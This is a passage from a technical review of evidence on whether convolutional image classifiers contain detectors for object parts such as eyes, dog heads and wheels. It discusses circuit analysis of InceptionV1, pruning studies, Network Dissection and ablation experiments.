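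Google Research labels a channel in the next layer, mixed4a, "Dog eyes" in its gallery of optimized images from the same network. Like the earlier "lizard eyes" label, this label describes a picture.

The team wrote whole articles about a few families of these channels but spent only a few minutes on many other channels. It had low confidence in some of its groupings.

### Reading a circuit from its weights

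Most earlier work on part detectors asked which images excite a channel. The circuits work adds a second source of evidence, the weights through which earlier channels produce the response. For a channel in a convolutional layer, the activation at position (x, y) is

a(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ_c Σ_(i,j) w_c(i, j) · a_c(x + i, y + j))

Here a_c is the activation map of earlier channel c, and w_c is a small grid of weights, for example 5 by 5, that connects channel c to the later channel. Each weight gives the effect of the earlier feature at one relative position. If the upper-left weight is positive, the earlier feature raises the later activation when it occurs there, and if the weight is negative, the feature lowers it.

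A single channel in mixed3b has 6,400 weights, because it has a 5-by-5 grid of weights for each of the 256 channels in mixed3a. To make sense of so many, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing Weights*, they usually start with the earlier channels that have the largest weights. They represent each of these channels by an optimized image, which serves as a memorable name, and draw its grid of weights beside it. The reader can then see which earlier features matter most to the later channel, and where.

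The curve detectors in mixed3b give the clearest result. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at one orientation. Its weights for an earlier curve detector of the same orientation are positive along a curved band, so it responds when short curves lie along the path of a longer one. Its weights for earlier detectors of the opposite orientation are negative all along that path. Olah and colleagues had expected something messy, but concluded that "you can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights."

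*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a similar pattern in channels that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a contrast often found at the edge of an object in focus. Most of the earlier channels that feed one of these detectors, mixed3a 110, either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse.

This kind of reading involves some shortcuts. Many InceptionV1 channels receive their input through a bottleneck, a step that compresses the earlier maps into fewer channels before the larger filter. The researchers multiply the bottleneck's weights by the larger filter's weights and ignore the rectification between them. Voss and colleagues show how this can mislead. Boundary detectors respond to a change from fine to smooth texture in either direction. Over two layers, the positive weights for one direction cancel the negative weights for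 the other, so fine texture appears to have no effect. Voss and colleagues also say they do not know how much the many small weights contribute.

### A toy head unit

The imaginary head neuron mentioned earlier is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that an eye channel and a snout channel each give 1 where their part is present and 0 elsewhere. The head unit has four weights and a bias:

- +1 for an eye at the upper left
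- +1 for an eye at the upper right
- +1 for a snout below
- −1 for an eye below
- a bias of −2

A normal face gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. An inverted face has its snout at the top and its eyes below, so the sum is −1 − 2 = −3, which rectification turns into 0. A unit that ignores position would add 1 for each eye and 1 for a snout, wherever they are, with the same bias of −2. The next table compares the two units.

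| Input | Head unit | Unit that ignores position |
|---|---|---|
| Normal face | 1 | 1 |
| Inverted face | 0 | 1 |
| Normal face with one eye covered | 0 | 0 |
| Two eyes in place, no snout | 0 | 0 |
| Normal face whose dark nose also excites the eye channel | 0 | 2 |

The bias of −2 means that neither unit responds to just two parts. In a real network the inputs vary in strength. If the input from each eye were 0.8 and the input from the snout were 0.9, the head unit would output 0.5.

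In the last row, the "eye" channel actually detects dark circles, so it also responds to the dog's nose. The nose adds 1 as a snout and subtracts 1 as an eye below, and the head unit stays at 0 for a normal face. The unit does not work, but its weights look sensible to someone who believes the label "eye", so interpreting a circuit correctly depends on labeling its inputs correctly.

The toy unit also fails on a dog in profile, which shows only one eye. A network can deal with this by detecting different views separately and combining the results.

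### Dog heads and cars

InceptionV1 does something like this for dogs. About a hundred of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, and the network has many channels for dog features. Olah and colleagues describe two mirrored paths through the network, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The paths stay separate over three layers. At each step, channels on one path have negative weights for the corresponding channels on the other. Later channels have positive weights for both paths and respond to a head facing either way.

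For example, suppose the evidence is 0.9 for a left-facing head and 0.3 for a right-facing one. If each path subtracts the other's value, the left path gives 0.6 and the right path gives 0, so a channel that adds the two gives 0.6. A jumble of dog features might give 0.8 on both sides. The two paths would then cancel each other and the channel would give 0, even though the jumble contains more total evidence for a head.

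Position also matters within each path. Some channels respond to a head together with a neck, and their weights for the head are positive only on the side where the head should be. Where the two paths join, the areas of positive weight extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout ends up at the same point whichever way the dog faces.

Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this structure. The network could have used a simpler method that responds to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, like the unit that ignores position. They add that some head features also reach the later channels directly, without passing through the left or right path. We therefore can't tell from the two paths alone how much the network depends on arrangement overall, and measuring that requires tests with rearranged images.

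In the talk slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports one test of whether the network uses this circuit. Removing the channel for right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals that face right. This particular error is predictable from the weights, so it is much better evidence than a general fall in accuracy would be. But a head with a neck is a large feature, and removing an eye detector might have much less effect, because the network would still detect the fur and snout.

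The car circuit is simpler. Channel 447 in the layer mixed4c responds to cars, and its strongest inputs include channels for windows and wheels. Its weights are positive for windows near the top of the grid and for wheels near the bottom. To check this, Voss and colleagues took the weights for all the earlier channels at each position of the grid and optimized an image to excite that combination. The resulting images show windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several channels that it shares with dogs, which is one reason some researchers prefer to study directions rather than single channels.

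Part detectors do not always come before detectors of wholes in InceptionV1. The gallery by Google Research shows dog snouts in mixed4d, two layers after the dog-head detector 4b:409, and wheels in mixed4c, the same layer as the car detector. These may be more specific versions of parts that earlier layers detect more crudely, since the gallery describes the mixed4d channel as responding to a particular kind of snout. But a channel after the head detector cannot be one of its inputs, so finding a part detector somewhere in the network does not show that the network uses it to build the whole.

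### Seven kinds of evidence for one detector

The circuits team made its most thorough case for the curve detectors, because artificial curves are easy to draw and the channels are only a few layers from the pixels. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence:

1. **Optimized images.** Gradient ascent reliably produces curves, and it continued to do so when the researchers rewarded variety.
2. **Dataset examples.** The photographs that excite a channel most contain curves at the expected orientation. Those that excite it moderately contain flatter or slightly rotated ones.
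3. **Synthetic images.** The channels respond to drawn curves on various backgrounds, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners.
4. **Joint tuning.** As a researcher rotates a photograph, one channel's response fades and that of the channel for the next orientation grows. Together the channels cover the full circle.
5. **Implementation.** The weights contain a recognizable method for detecting curves, with no sign of a second cause of activation.
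6. **Use.** Later channels that depend on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved things.
7. **Handwritten weights.** A person can write weights that do the same job. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built artificial curve neurons in this way and found that they approximate the natural ones across a range of sizes and orientations.

The seven kinds complement each other. Photographs of clocks are among those that most excite the curve detector 3b:379, so someone who saw only the dataset examples might call it a clock detector. Its response to drawn curves rules that out, but drawings don't show how it responds to ordinary photographs.

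One of the researchers sorted over 800 ordinary photographs by hand without seeing how strongly they excited 3b:379. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. But strong activations are rare, and most of the images labelled as curves excited the channel weakly or not at all. The team attributes this partly to labelling errors, which also kept it from calculating what share of curves the channel finds. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the channel's total activation. The channel clearly responds to curves, but even this evidence does not show that it meets the standard of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues for a good detector.

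There is much less evidence for the early eye detectors. The team identified families like these mainly from optimized images, dataset examples and the weights into and out of each channel. The test with buttons and plain circles would be the most useful evidence to add.

Dog heads are harder to draw than curves, although the team suggests rendering them from a 3D model. Olah uses two kinds of pictures to argue that channel 4b:409 detects dog heads. The photographs that activate it show dogs' heads, but he considers that it might detect only snouts and have a large receptive field, or detect a kind of fur that grows only on the head. The optimized image shows a snout, eyes and fur arranged like a head, and Olah concludes that the channel responds to the combination.

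This argument counts against a pure snout detector, since the search would have no reason to add eyes, but it does not show how much the eyes matter. If a snout contributed 90 percent of the activation and the eyes 5 percent, gradient ascent would still draw the eyes. Fur is also harder to rule out than the slides suggest. Unit 143 of the same network seems to respond mostly to fur, yet its image also looks like the top of a dog's head. The circuit is better evidence than the picture that 4b:409 detects dog heads. Olah and colleagues include the unit in their diagram of the dog-head circuit, which spans layers mixed3b to mixed4c.

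### Cutting a network down to one feature

A circuit diagram shows a handful of connections and leaves out thousands. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) raise this problem with the car circuit. They ask what justifies choosing those connections, and whether the car channel would behave the same way without the others. They also point out that explaining car detection by windows and wheels leaves open how the network detects those parts.

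Their method, circuit pruning, removes connections throughout the earlier layers while trying to keep one feature's activations the same. If f(x) is the original activation for image x and f′(x) the activation after pruning, they want to minimize

Σ |f(x) − f′(x)|

over a set of images, while keeping only a fixed number of connections. Each connection is a kernel, meaning the grid of weights between one earlier and one later channel. A kernel either keeps its trained weights or becomes zero. The researchers allow no further training, because they want a circuit that already exists inside the network.

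There are far too many combinations of kernels to try them all, so the method scores each kernel separately. The version that worked best multiplies each value in the kernel's output map by the rate at which the feature changes with that value, ignores the sign, and averages over the map. For example, an output of 10 with a rate of 0.01 scores 0.1, while an output of 2 with a rate of 0.5 scores 1, so the second kernel matters more to the feature despite its smaller output. The method adds up each kernel's scores over many images and keeps the kernels with the highest totals.

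Hamblin and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception, ResNet18 and a version of AlexNet they had trained to have many weights near zero. They pruned circuits for 60 randomly chosen channels in each network and compared activations on 2,000 photographs before and after pruning. Pruning by the gradient-based scores preserved the activations better than pruning by weight size.

That result matters for circuits that people read by hand, because Voss and colleagues generally choose connections by weight size, and a large weight has little effect if the earlier channel is rarely active. The two situations differ somewhat, since Hamblin and colleagues ranked kernels across several layers and Voss and colleagues usually look at the inputs to one channel. Even so, a diagram of the largest weights may omit important connections and include unimportant ones.

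Some of the pruned circuits are tiny. Channel 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer depends on 12,864 kernels, but Hamblin and colleagues found a circuit of 13 kernels whose activations correlate highly with the channel's original activations. The circuit's most important path detects a magenta dot to the right of the centre. The optimized image for the full channel looks much more complicated and would probably have led a researcher to a more elaborate explanation.

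Other channels lost their original behaviour quickly as kernels were removed. In the specially trained AlexNet, all 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 with their original behaviour after half of their kernels were removed. Results varied widely between channels under heavier pruning. Some features therefore have small circuits, but researchers cannot assume that every feature does.

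A channel in AlexNet's fourth layer that seems to detect concentric circles is the best example of composition in this work. Hamblin and colleagues showed it quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and orientations, then pruned the network to preserve the channel's response to one arc. The smaller circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at that orientation, but not to arcs at other orientations. A circuit for a second orientation shared less than a tenth of its kernels with the first. Right-angled corners lowered the channel's activation, again through largely separate circuits for different orientations. So the channel detects a circle by combining separate detectors for its arcs with others that lower the activation when corners are present. AlexNet is therefore a second network that shows hierarchical composition, though the parts here are arcs rather than eyes.

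*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* applies pruning to whole categories. Each circuit was scored on how well it did the original output's job. The median circuit needed only 5 percent of the connections to reach 85 percent of the unpruned network's score. The score often rose at first as connections were removed. At the peak, the median was 188 percent of the original score, with 13.3 percent of the connections left. The paper suggests that this happens because the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing paths. If so, a pruned circuit may leave out something the network needs when several categories compete.

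Pruning addresses the complaint that researchers choose connections by visual inspection, but it does not show what the remaining connections represent. Someone still has to look at a channel and decide whether it responds to an eye, a circle or a patch of fur.

### Hand-picked circuits in one network

The main objection to the circuits work is that it describes a few striking examples from a single network. Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. Coverage was about 80 percent in the early layers, so it must have been much lower in the later ones, where most heads and cars appear. Researchers are likely to publish the circuits that make sense to them first, and the dog-head circuit doesn't show how many other channels have equally clear circuits. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) says the project recognized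 at the time that polysemantic neurons were a major limitation.

The team reduced this problem for the early layers by publishing the weights between each channel and the 50 channels most strongly connected to it on either side. Readers worried about cherry-picking can examine channels that the articles do not discuss. The team also argues that claims about circuits are easy to disprove, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. The test on right-facing animals is an example, but a random sample of channels, with predictions written down in advance, would be a stronger test.

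The same features recur in other networks, which counters the objection that only one was studied. Olah and colleagues report curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. They also found a couple of low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, and in ordinary convolutional networks that they trained from scratch. Such features are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of InceptionV1.

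But these are features of the early layers, and the team calls its evidence anecdotal. It does not show that other networks have the same eye detectors or the same two paths for dog heads. Finding a channel in another network that responds to the same photographs would not be enough either, because, as Olah and colleagues point out, a fur detector and a dog-body detector could have highly correlated activations and still be different features. They say a proper test would identify the same features across several layers of several networks, then check that the weights between those features have the same structure.

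Hamblin and colleagues showed that small circuits exist in several networks, but did not match the parts in one network to those in another. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) studies layers mixed4a to mixed4e, where the dog-head and car circuits lie, but again in InceptionV1. The evidence for recurrence across networks is therefore good for curves but much weaker for eyes and heads.

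## The view that single neurons are weak part detectors

The circuits team identified most of its eye units from pictures and weights. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues instead scored AlexNet's filters against boxes drawn around object parts in photographs. About a third of the parts had a reasonably good detector, but cat eyes did not. Other researchers argue that one should not look for part detectors in single neurons, because a network may represent each part across many channels.

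### Scoring filters against annotated parts

The photographs came from PASCAL-Part, a collection in which people have outlined the parts of animals, vehicles and other objects. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues turned the outlines into boxes, merged labels such as "front-left wheel" and "back-left wheel", and dropped parts that were tiny or had very few examples. This left 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. Their main network was an AlexNet trained first to classify ImageNet photographs and then to detect objects.

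For each filter and each part, the test works as follows:

1. Crop the photograph to the object, with a small margin, and stretch the crop to the network's fixed input size.
2. Find every local peak in the filter's activation map. Each peak counts as a detection, and its height gives the confidence of that detection.
3. Start from the peak's receptive field and adjust its position, width and height to fit the part. A regression makes this adjustment from the peak's location and the nine activations in and around it. The researchers fitted a separate regression for every pair of filter and part.
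4. Accept the detection if its box and the part's true box have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.4. IoU is the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together.
5. Rank all the detections by confidence and calculate the average precision (AP), which is 100 for a filter that finds every instance before it makes any false alarm.

Suppose the photographs contain 200 eyes, and 20 of a filter's 50 highest peaks are on eyes. If only those 50 peaks count as detections, the filter's precision (the share of detections that are correct) is 40 percent and its recall (the share of eyes found) is 10 percent. AP averages the precision over all levels of recall.

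With the regression, the best layer-5 filter for each part averaged 19.0 AP, compared with 6.1 without it. This help seems fair, because a filter that always fires at the same place relative to a wheel is a wheel detector even if its receptive field covers half the car. The researchers also favoured the filters by ignoring the background outside the object's box and by using photographs that the network had already seen in training.

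One filter might respond to a cat's ear from the front and another to the same ear from the side, so the researchers also tested combinations of filters, pooling all their detections. A layer with 256 filters has too many combinations to try them all, so they used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 200 random combinations, favours those with a high AP, mixes and randomly alters them, and repeats this for 100 generations. The combinations it found raised the layer-5 average from 19.0 to 24.2. Using all 256 filters at once gave only 9.2, because the irrelevant ones added false alarms.

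The best filter combinations in layer 5 scored above 30 AP for 34 of the 105 parts, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call that threshold generous. If false alarms are ignored, combinations for 71 parts found more than half of the instances. Many filters therefore respond to parts, but they also respond to much else.

The extra object-detection training made little difference. An AlexNet trained only to classify ImageNet photographs averaged 23.2 in layer 5 with filter combinations, against 24.2 for the main network. The deeper VGG-16 averaged 22.1 as a classifier and 26.1 after detection training. An AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, a task where object parts matter less, averaged 18.1.

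### Why cat eyes score so low

The table gives the AP of the best single filter in each layer of the main network.

| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat eye | 0.6 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Cat ear | 1.9 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 17.5 |
| Cat head | 16.8 | 21.2 | 30.6 | 44.5 | 53.9 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.2 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 60.0 | 57.1 |
| Average of 105 parts | 9.0 | 12.4 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 19.0 |

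Scores for most parts rise towards the later layers, but the score for cat eyes peaks in layers 2 and 3 and then falls by more than half. Combining filters barely helps. The best result for cat eyes in any layer is 12.0, from three filters in layer 2. The filters in layers 2 and 3 carry some information about eyes, since the best layer-1 filter scores only 0.6, but all these scores are far below 30.

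Small size partly explains this. Across all 105 parts, a part's AP had a correlation of 0.7 with its size relative to the object, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Some fairly small parts, such as bicycle wheels and people's heads, were detected well, but they still cover about 20 percent of the object, much more than an eye does.

The IoU rule is also harder on small parts. If two square boxes of side s are the same size and one is shifted sideways by d, then

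IoU = (s − d) / (s + d)

which is at least 0.4 as long as d is no more than about 43 percent of s. A detection can therefore miss a 100-pixel head by 43 pixels and still count, but it can miss a 20-pixel eye by only 8. Neighbouring values in AlexNet's layers 3 to 5 are 16 pixels apart in the input, so an eye may lie 8 pixels from the nearest position both horizontally and vertically. A 20-pixel box centred on that position has an IoU of only 0.22 with the eye. The regression can correct some of this error, because the activations around a peak help to show where between two positions the eye lies, but it is a simple linear formula and won't correct all of it.

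The rule cannot easily explain why the score falls from 10.8 in layer 3 to 4.3 in layer 5, since both layers have the same spacing. The later filters may respond to larger features, such as heads. Layer 5 has larger receptive fields, so its peaks might mark the position of an eye less precisely, but this explanation is less likely because scores for cat ears, which are also fairly small, more than triple between the same two layers.

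Stretching the crops probably has a mixed effect. If a cat lying down fills a box 400 pixels wide and 200 high, fitting the crop into AlexNet's 227-by-227 input turns a round eye 20 pixels across into an oval about 11 pixels wide and 23 high. A filter for round eyes would match it poorly, but the network was trained for detection on crops like these, so its filters may have adapted. Cropping also brings all the cats to a similar size, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues think helps the filters.

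The measurement therefore makes eye detectors look somewhat worse than they are. A researcher could find out by how much by repeating the test on close-ups of faces and accepting any peak near the centre of an eye. I expect the scores would be higher, but probably still not good in layer 5.

### What people see in the same filters

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then asked what share of filters respond to any part, including parts that PASCAL-Part does not label. For each of the 256 filters in layer 5 and each of the 16 kinds of object, an annotator looked at the ten images that activated the filter most strongly, with the active regions highlighted. The filter counted as systematic if at least seven of the ten showed the same concept, which the annotator named. Two annotators who answered the same questions chose the same type of answer 79 percent of the time.

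On average, for each kind of object, 7 percent of the filters (about 18) responded to a part, 3 percent to background such as grass, and 10 percent to other things, including colours, textures, pieces of parts and groups of parts. Most of the rest matched nothing the annotators could identify. One filter responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats, so its label would depend on which photographs the annotator saw.

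By this test, 59 of the 105 labelled parts had a matching filter, compared with 34 by AP. The annotators saw only the ten strongest responses, whereas AP also reflects missed parts and false alarms across all the photographs. This difference largely explains why visual inspection finds part detectors so readily.

The filters that respond to parts are also unusually influential. The researchers set one filter's map to zero at a time and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. On average, only 9 of the 256 filters stood out for their influence on a given class. Removing those nine together lowered the average class score of 69.2 by 48.6, while removing the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8. The annotators judged that 40 percent of the influential filters responded to parts, compared with 7 percent of all filters. Most filters in layer 5 are therefore not part detectors, but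 many of the ones that matter most for a class are.

The researchers also blacked out each part in the photographs. Parts tended to have better detectors if removing them lowered the class score more, with a correlation of 0.65. This fits the idea that training produces detectors for useful parts. But the fall in the score correlated even more strongly with the part's size, at 0.87, so size could account for much of the relationship.

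### The case for a distributed code

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes a long-running disagreement about how selective single units are. Some researchers report "grandmother cells", neurons that each respond to only one thing, such as a person's grandmother. Others make the weaker claim that some units are object detectors, and still others emphasize codes that spread information over many units.

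Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned whether single units deserve special attention. Besides ranking images by a single activation, they ranked them by a random weighted sum of a layer's activations,

v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

where the v's are random numbers. Such a sum is a random direction in the layer. In a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, the top images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for single units. The researchers concluded that the layer as a whole carries the meaning, and that its individual units are no better than random mixtures.

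The comparison relied on looking at the few images with the highest values in each direction, which is weak evidence. Photographs with similar content tend to produce similar activations in many channels, so the top images for almost any direction may look alike. People are also good at finding a theme in a row of pictures. Szegedy and colleagues note that such an analysis does not explain how a network behaves on other inputs.

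*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) used a stricter test, calculating how well each filter in layer 5 of AlexNet could by itself separate one kind of object from 19 others. Only a few kinds, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a filter that came close to being a grandmother cell.

They then counted how many filters a linear classifier needed to recognize each kind of object. For each kind, they trained the classifier on all 256 filters, ranked the filters by the size of their weights and retrained it using only the top few. For people, one filter gave half of the full performance and 15 gave 90 percent. The classifier needed 20 filters to reach 90 percent for cats, 80 for birds and 100 for cows, but around 30 to 40 for most kinds. The most useful filters overlapped little between different kinds of object.

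These results are evidence against single neurons that detect whole objects, but weaker evidence against single neurons that detect parts. Even if a network had one perfect detector for each part, recognizing a bird in many poses could still take dozens of these detectors. The findings of Agrawal and colleagues are therefore compatible with both a distributed code and the view that networks build wholes from parts.

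Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, tested the distributed view directly on parts. At each position in a layer of VGG-16, they combined the values of all the channels into one list, called a population response. They scaled the lists to the same overall magnitude and grouped those from many photographs of one kind of object into clusters. Each cluster serves as a part detector, which fires wherever the population response is close enough to the cluster's centre.

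A made-up example with two channels shows why this can work. Suppose one channel responds to dark circles and the other to fur.

| Image patch | Dark-circle channel | Fur channel | Distance from the eye cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal's eye | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Button | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Furry flank | 0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |

The first channel responds more to the button than to the eye, and the second responds more to the flank than to the eye. Neither channel alone is a good eye detector, but the distance from the cluster, calculated after scaling, separates the eye from the button and the flank. The genetic algorithm of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues could not have found this solution because it pooled the detections of different filters and so could not require two filters to respond at once. The low scores for its combinations of filters therefore do not rule out a good distributed code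 for eyes.

Wang and colleagues compared the best cluster for each part with the best single filter, scoring both by average precision, where a perfect detector scores 1. On their most detailed set of annotations, clusters averaged 0.53 for cars and single filters averaged 0.36. The scores were 0.83 and 0.75 for bicycles, and 0.37 and 0.28 for aeroplanes. Clusters did better even when there were only 64 of them, compared with the layer's 512 filters.

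Clusters had one advantage in the comparison, because the researchers formed them separately for each kind of object, while the same filters are used for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The test was also more lenient about position than the IoU rule, since a detection could count if its centre was within 56 pixels of the part's. The most important limitation for eyes is that all six kinds of object were vehicles. Wang and colleagues give good evidence that populations detect wheels and windows better than single filters do, but it is still a reasonable guess, not a finding, that the same is true of eyes.

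### How Network Dissection labels units

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, defended single units with a method that labels them automatically. Like many papers on this subject, theirs uses "unit" for a whole channel. The method relies on Broden, a collection of photographs labeled with 1,197 concepts, 234 of which are parts. Most labels mark the exact pixels that a concept covers.

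For each unit, the method runs all the photographs through the network and finds the threshold that only the top 0.5 percent of its activations exceed. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the photograph and marks the regions above the threshold. It then compares these regions with the labelled pixels for every concept:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

M is the region the unit marks, L is the region labelled with the concept, and the sums are over the photographs. The unit receives the label with the highest IoU and counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

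This threshold is much lower than the 0.4 that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used, although the two numbers measure different things. They used theirs to judge whether a single box was correct, while Network Dissection adds up pixels over the whole collection. If a unit's regions and a concept's regions have the same total area, an IoU of 0.04 is reached when just under 8 percent of the unit's area lies on the concept. A unit can therefore count as a detector even if most of what it marks is something else.

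The method can also miss good detectors of small parts. Suppose eyes cover 0.01 percent of the pixels in the photographs and the method makes a unit mark 0.5 percent of them. Even if the unit marks every eye, its IoU is only 0.02 and it fails the test, because it has to mark 50 times the area that eyes cover.

### Why rotating a layer loses most concepts

Zhou and colleagues used these scores to test the claim that units are no better than random directions. They took the 256 units in layer 5 of an AlexNet trained on scenes and applied a random rotation, which replaces each activation with a weighted sum of all 256. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, though it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as meaningful as units. Smaller rotations removed fewer concepts, and rotating an AlexNet trained on ImageNet also removed many.

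The reason is easiest to see with two channels, one for eyes (e) and one for wheels (w). Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

r₁ = 0.71e + 0.71w
r₂ = −0.71e + 0.71w

The first new value responds equally to eyes and wheels, so it matches neither label well. The second still responds to wheels, but neither value responds only to eyes. With 256 channels, each new value mixes all of them, and its strongest responses usually come from many unrelated things.

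The rotation loses no information, since e = 0.71(r₁ − r₂) recovers the eye channel almost exactly. A network can work equally well with the rotated values if the next layer's weights undo the rotation. When the researchers retrained the upper layers of AlexNet, accuracy was 51.9 percent with the original activations and 51.7 percent with rotated ones. Good classification therefore does not require meaningful units, but ordinary training tends to produce them anyway. One plausible reason is that rectification acts on each channel separately, which makes the original channels different from arbitrary mixtures.

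The experiment also helps to explain what Szegedy and colleagues saw. The top images for one rotated mixture consistently showed heads, but the mixture's IoU with heads over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit.

Network Dissection therefore refutes the strong claim that units are no better than random directions. It does not show that units are the best directions, because a carefully chosen mixture of units might detect eyes much better than either a single unit or a random mixture.

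### Parts in VGG-16

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied a newer version of the method to a VGG-16 trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. They used another network instead of people to mark 1,825 concepts in the photographs, and raised the share of activations above the threshold from 0.5 to 1 percent.

| Concepts matched by at least one unit | Third-last convolutional layer | Last convolutional layer |
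|---|---|---|
| Kinds of object | 28 | 51 |
| Parts | 25 | 22 |
| Materials | 9 | 12 |
| Colours | 8 | 8 |

The number of parts detected peaks two layers before the end, while the number of objects detected is highest in the last convolutional layer. We would expect this order if the network built objects from parts, but the counts alone cannot confirm that it does. The network was trained to classify scenes, and whole objects are useful clues to a scene, so an animal classifier might have a different balance of parts and objects.

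A unit that outlines an object poorly can still be good at detecting whether the object is present. Unit 150 had an IoU of only 0.09 with airplanes, but Bau and colleagues used it to separate ImageNet's airplane photographs from its other photographs with 85.6 percent accuracy, weighting the two groups equally. They only checked whether the unit's highest activation in each photograph passed a threshold. This kind of test would be too easy for identifying eye detectors, because a head detector would also do well on photographs that contain eyes.

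### Mistakes in automatic labels

To check the automatic labels, Zhou and colleagues showed people the top image patches for units in AlexNet and asked whether the label described most of them. For units that people had found interpretable, the share of positive votes for automatic labels rose from 37 percent in layer 1 to 71 percent in layer 5. Labels written by people received 76 to 91 percent, depending on the layer. For part detectors in layer 5, the automatic labels received 75 percent and the human ones 88 percent.

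Network Dissection's labels sometimes differ from people's in understandable ways. It labelled one unit "chequered" where people saw windows, and another "crosswalk" where they saw horizontal lines. The method can choose only from a fixed list of concepts. If the list had no entry for whiskers, a whisker detector might be labelled "cat", because all the pixels it marks belong to cats, and a researcher counting part detectors would miss it. The 2020 version has a longer list, but mistakes by the network that marks the concepts can also affect the labels.

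More recent methods can work without a list. DEXTER adjusts a text prompt, so it also produces a description in words, which could in principle name whiskers or a particular kind of eye. But a neuron's preferred pattern may have no short description, so the 2026 criticism that prompts lose information applies to labels too.

### Removing single units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test how much networks depend on single units. For each unit, they compared the drop in performance after ablating it with how strongly the unit favoured one class over the others.

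Units that strongly favoured one class were no more important than the rest. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between how strongly a unit favoured one class and how much it mattered was only 0.095, where 1 would mean that the two measures put the units in the same order and 0 that they were unrelated. In a network for small photographs it was −0.428, so units that favoured one class more strongly tended to matter less. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, such units also did not appear to matter more. The researchers concluded that a network may not need highly selective units to perform well.

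This finding applies only indirectly to part detectors. A perfect eye detector would respond to hundreds of animal classes, so it would not be strongly selective for any one of them. Morcos and colleagues say they studied selectivity only for classes, not for features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy hides the effect of removing a unit. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point fall in one of 365 classes lowers the average by just 0.06 points.

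In the scene network, removing a waterfall unit cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. More than half of the layer-5 units, when removed, cut accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some of those drops may be partly due to chance, since the researchers picked the largest of 365 drops for each unit, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 50 points. The most relevant result comes from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, where removing a wheel unit did the most damage to classes in which wheels are an important part. This shows a classifier using a part detector to recognize whole objects.

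Removing one unit at a time can also underestimate that unit's role. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that other units may carry the same information, in which case the network loses little until several are removed. It adds that removing a unit shows only whether a trained network relies on it. A network prevented from forming such units during training might learn another method that works just as well.

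To account for duplicated information, Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from their VGG-16 and measured how well it could still tell ski resorts from other scenes, where chance is 50 percent. They chose the groups by ranking units on the training photographs and measured accuracy on separate photographs, so the results are less likely to reflect a lucky choice of units.

| Units in the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on ski resorts |
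|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 lowered accuracy over all 365 scenes only slightly, from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. Other scenes gave similar results. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0 percent, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

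These experiments are good evidence that networks rely on small groups of recognizable units, at least for scenes. The evidence for eyes is much weaker. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues removed AlexNet's layer-5 filters one at a time, most of the influential filters for cats responded to parts of the head. Those filters probably respond to larger regions of the face that include the eyes, since the AP for cat eyes in that layer was only 4.3.

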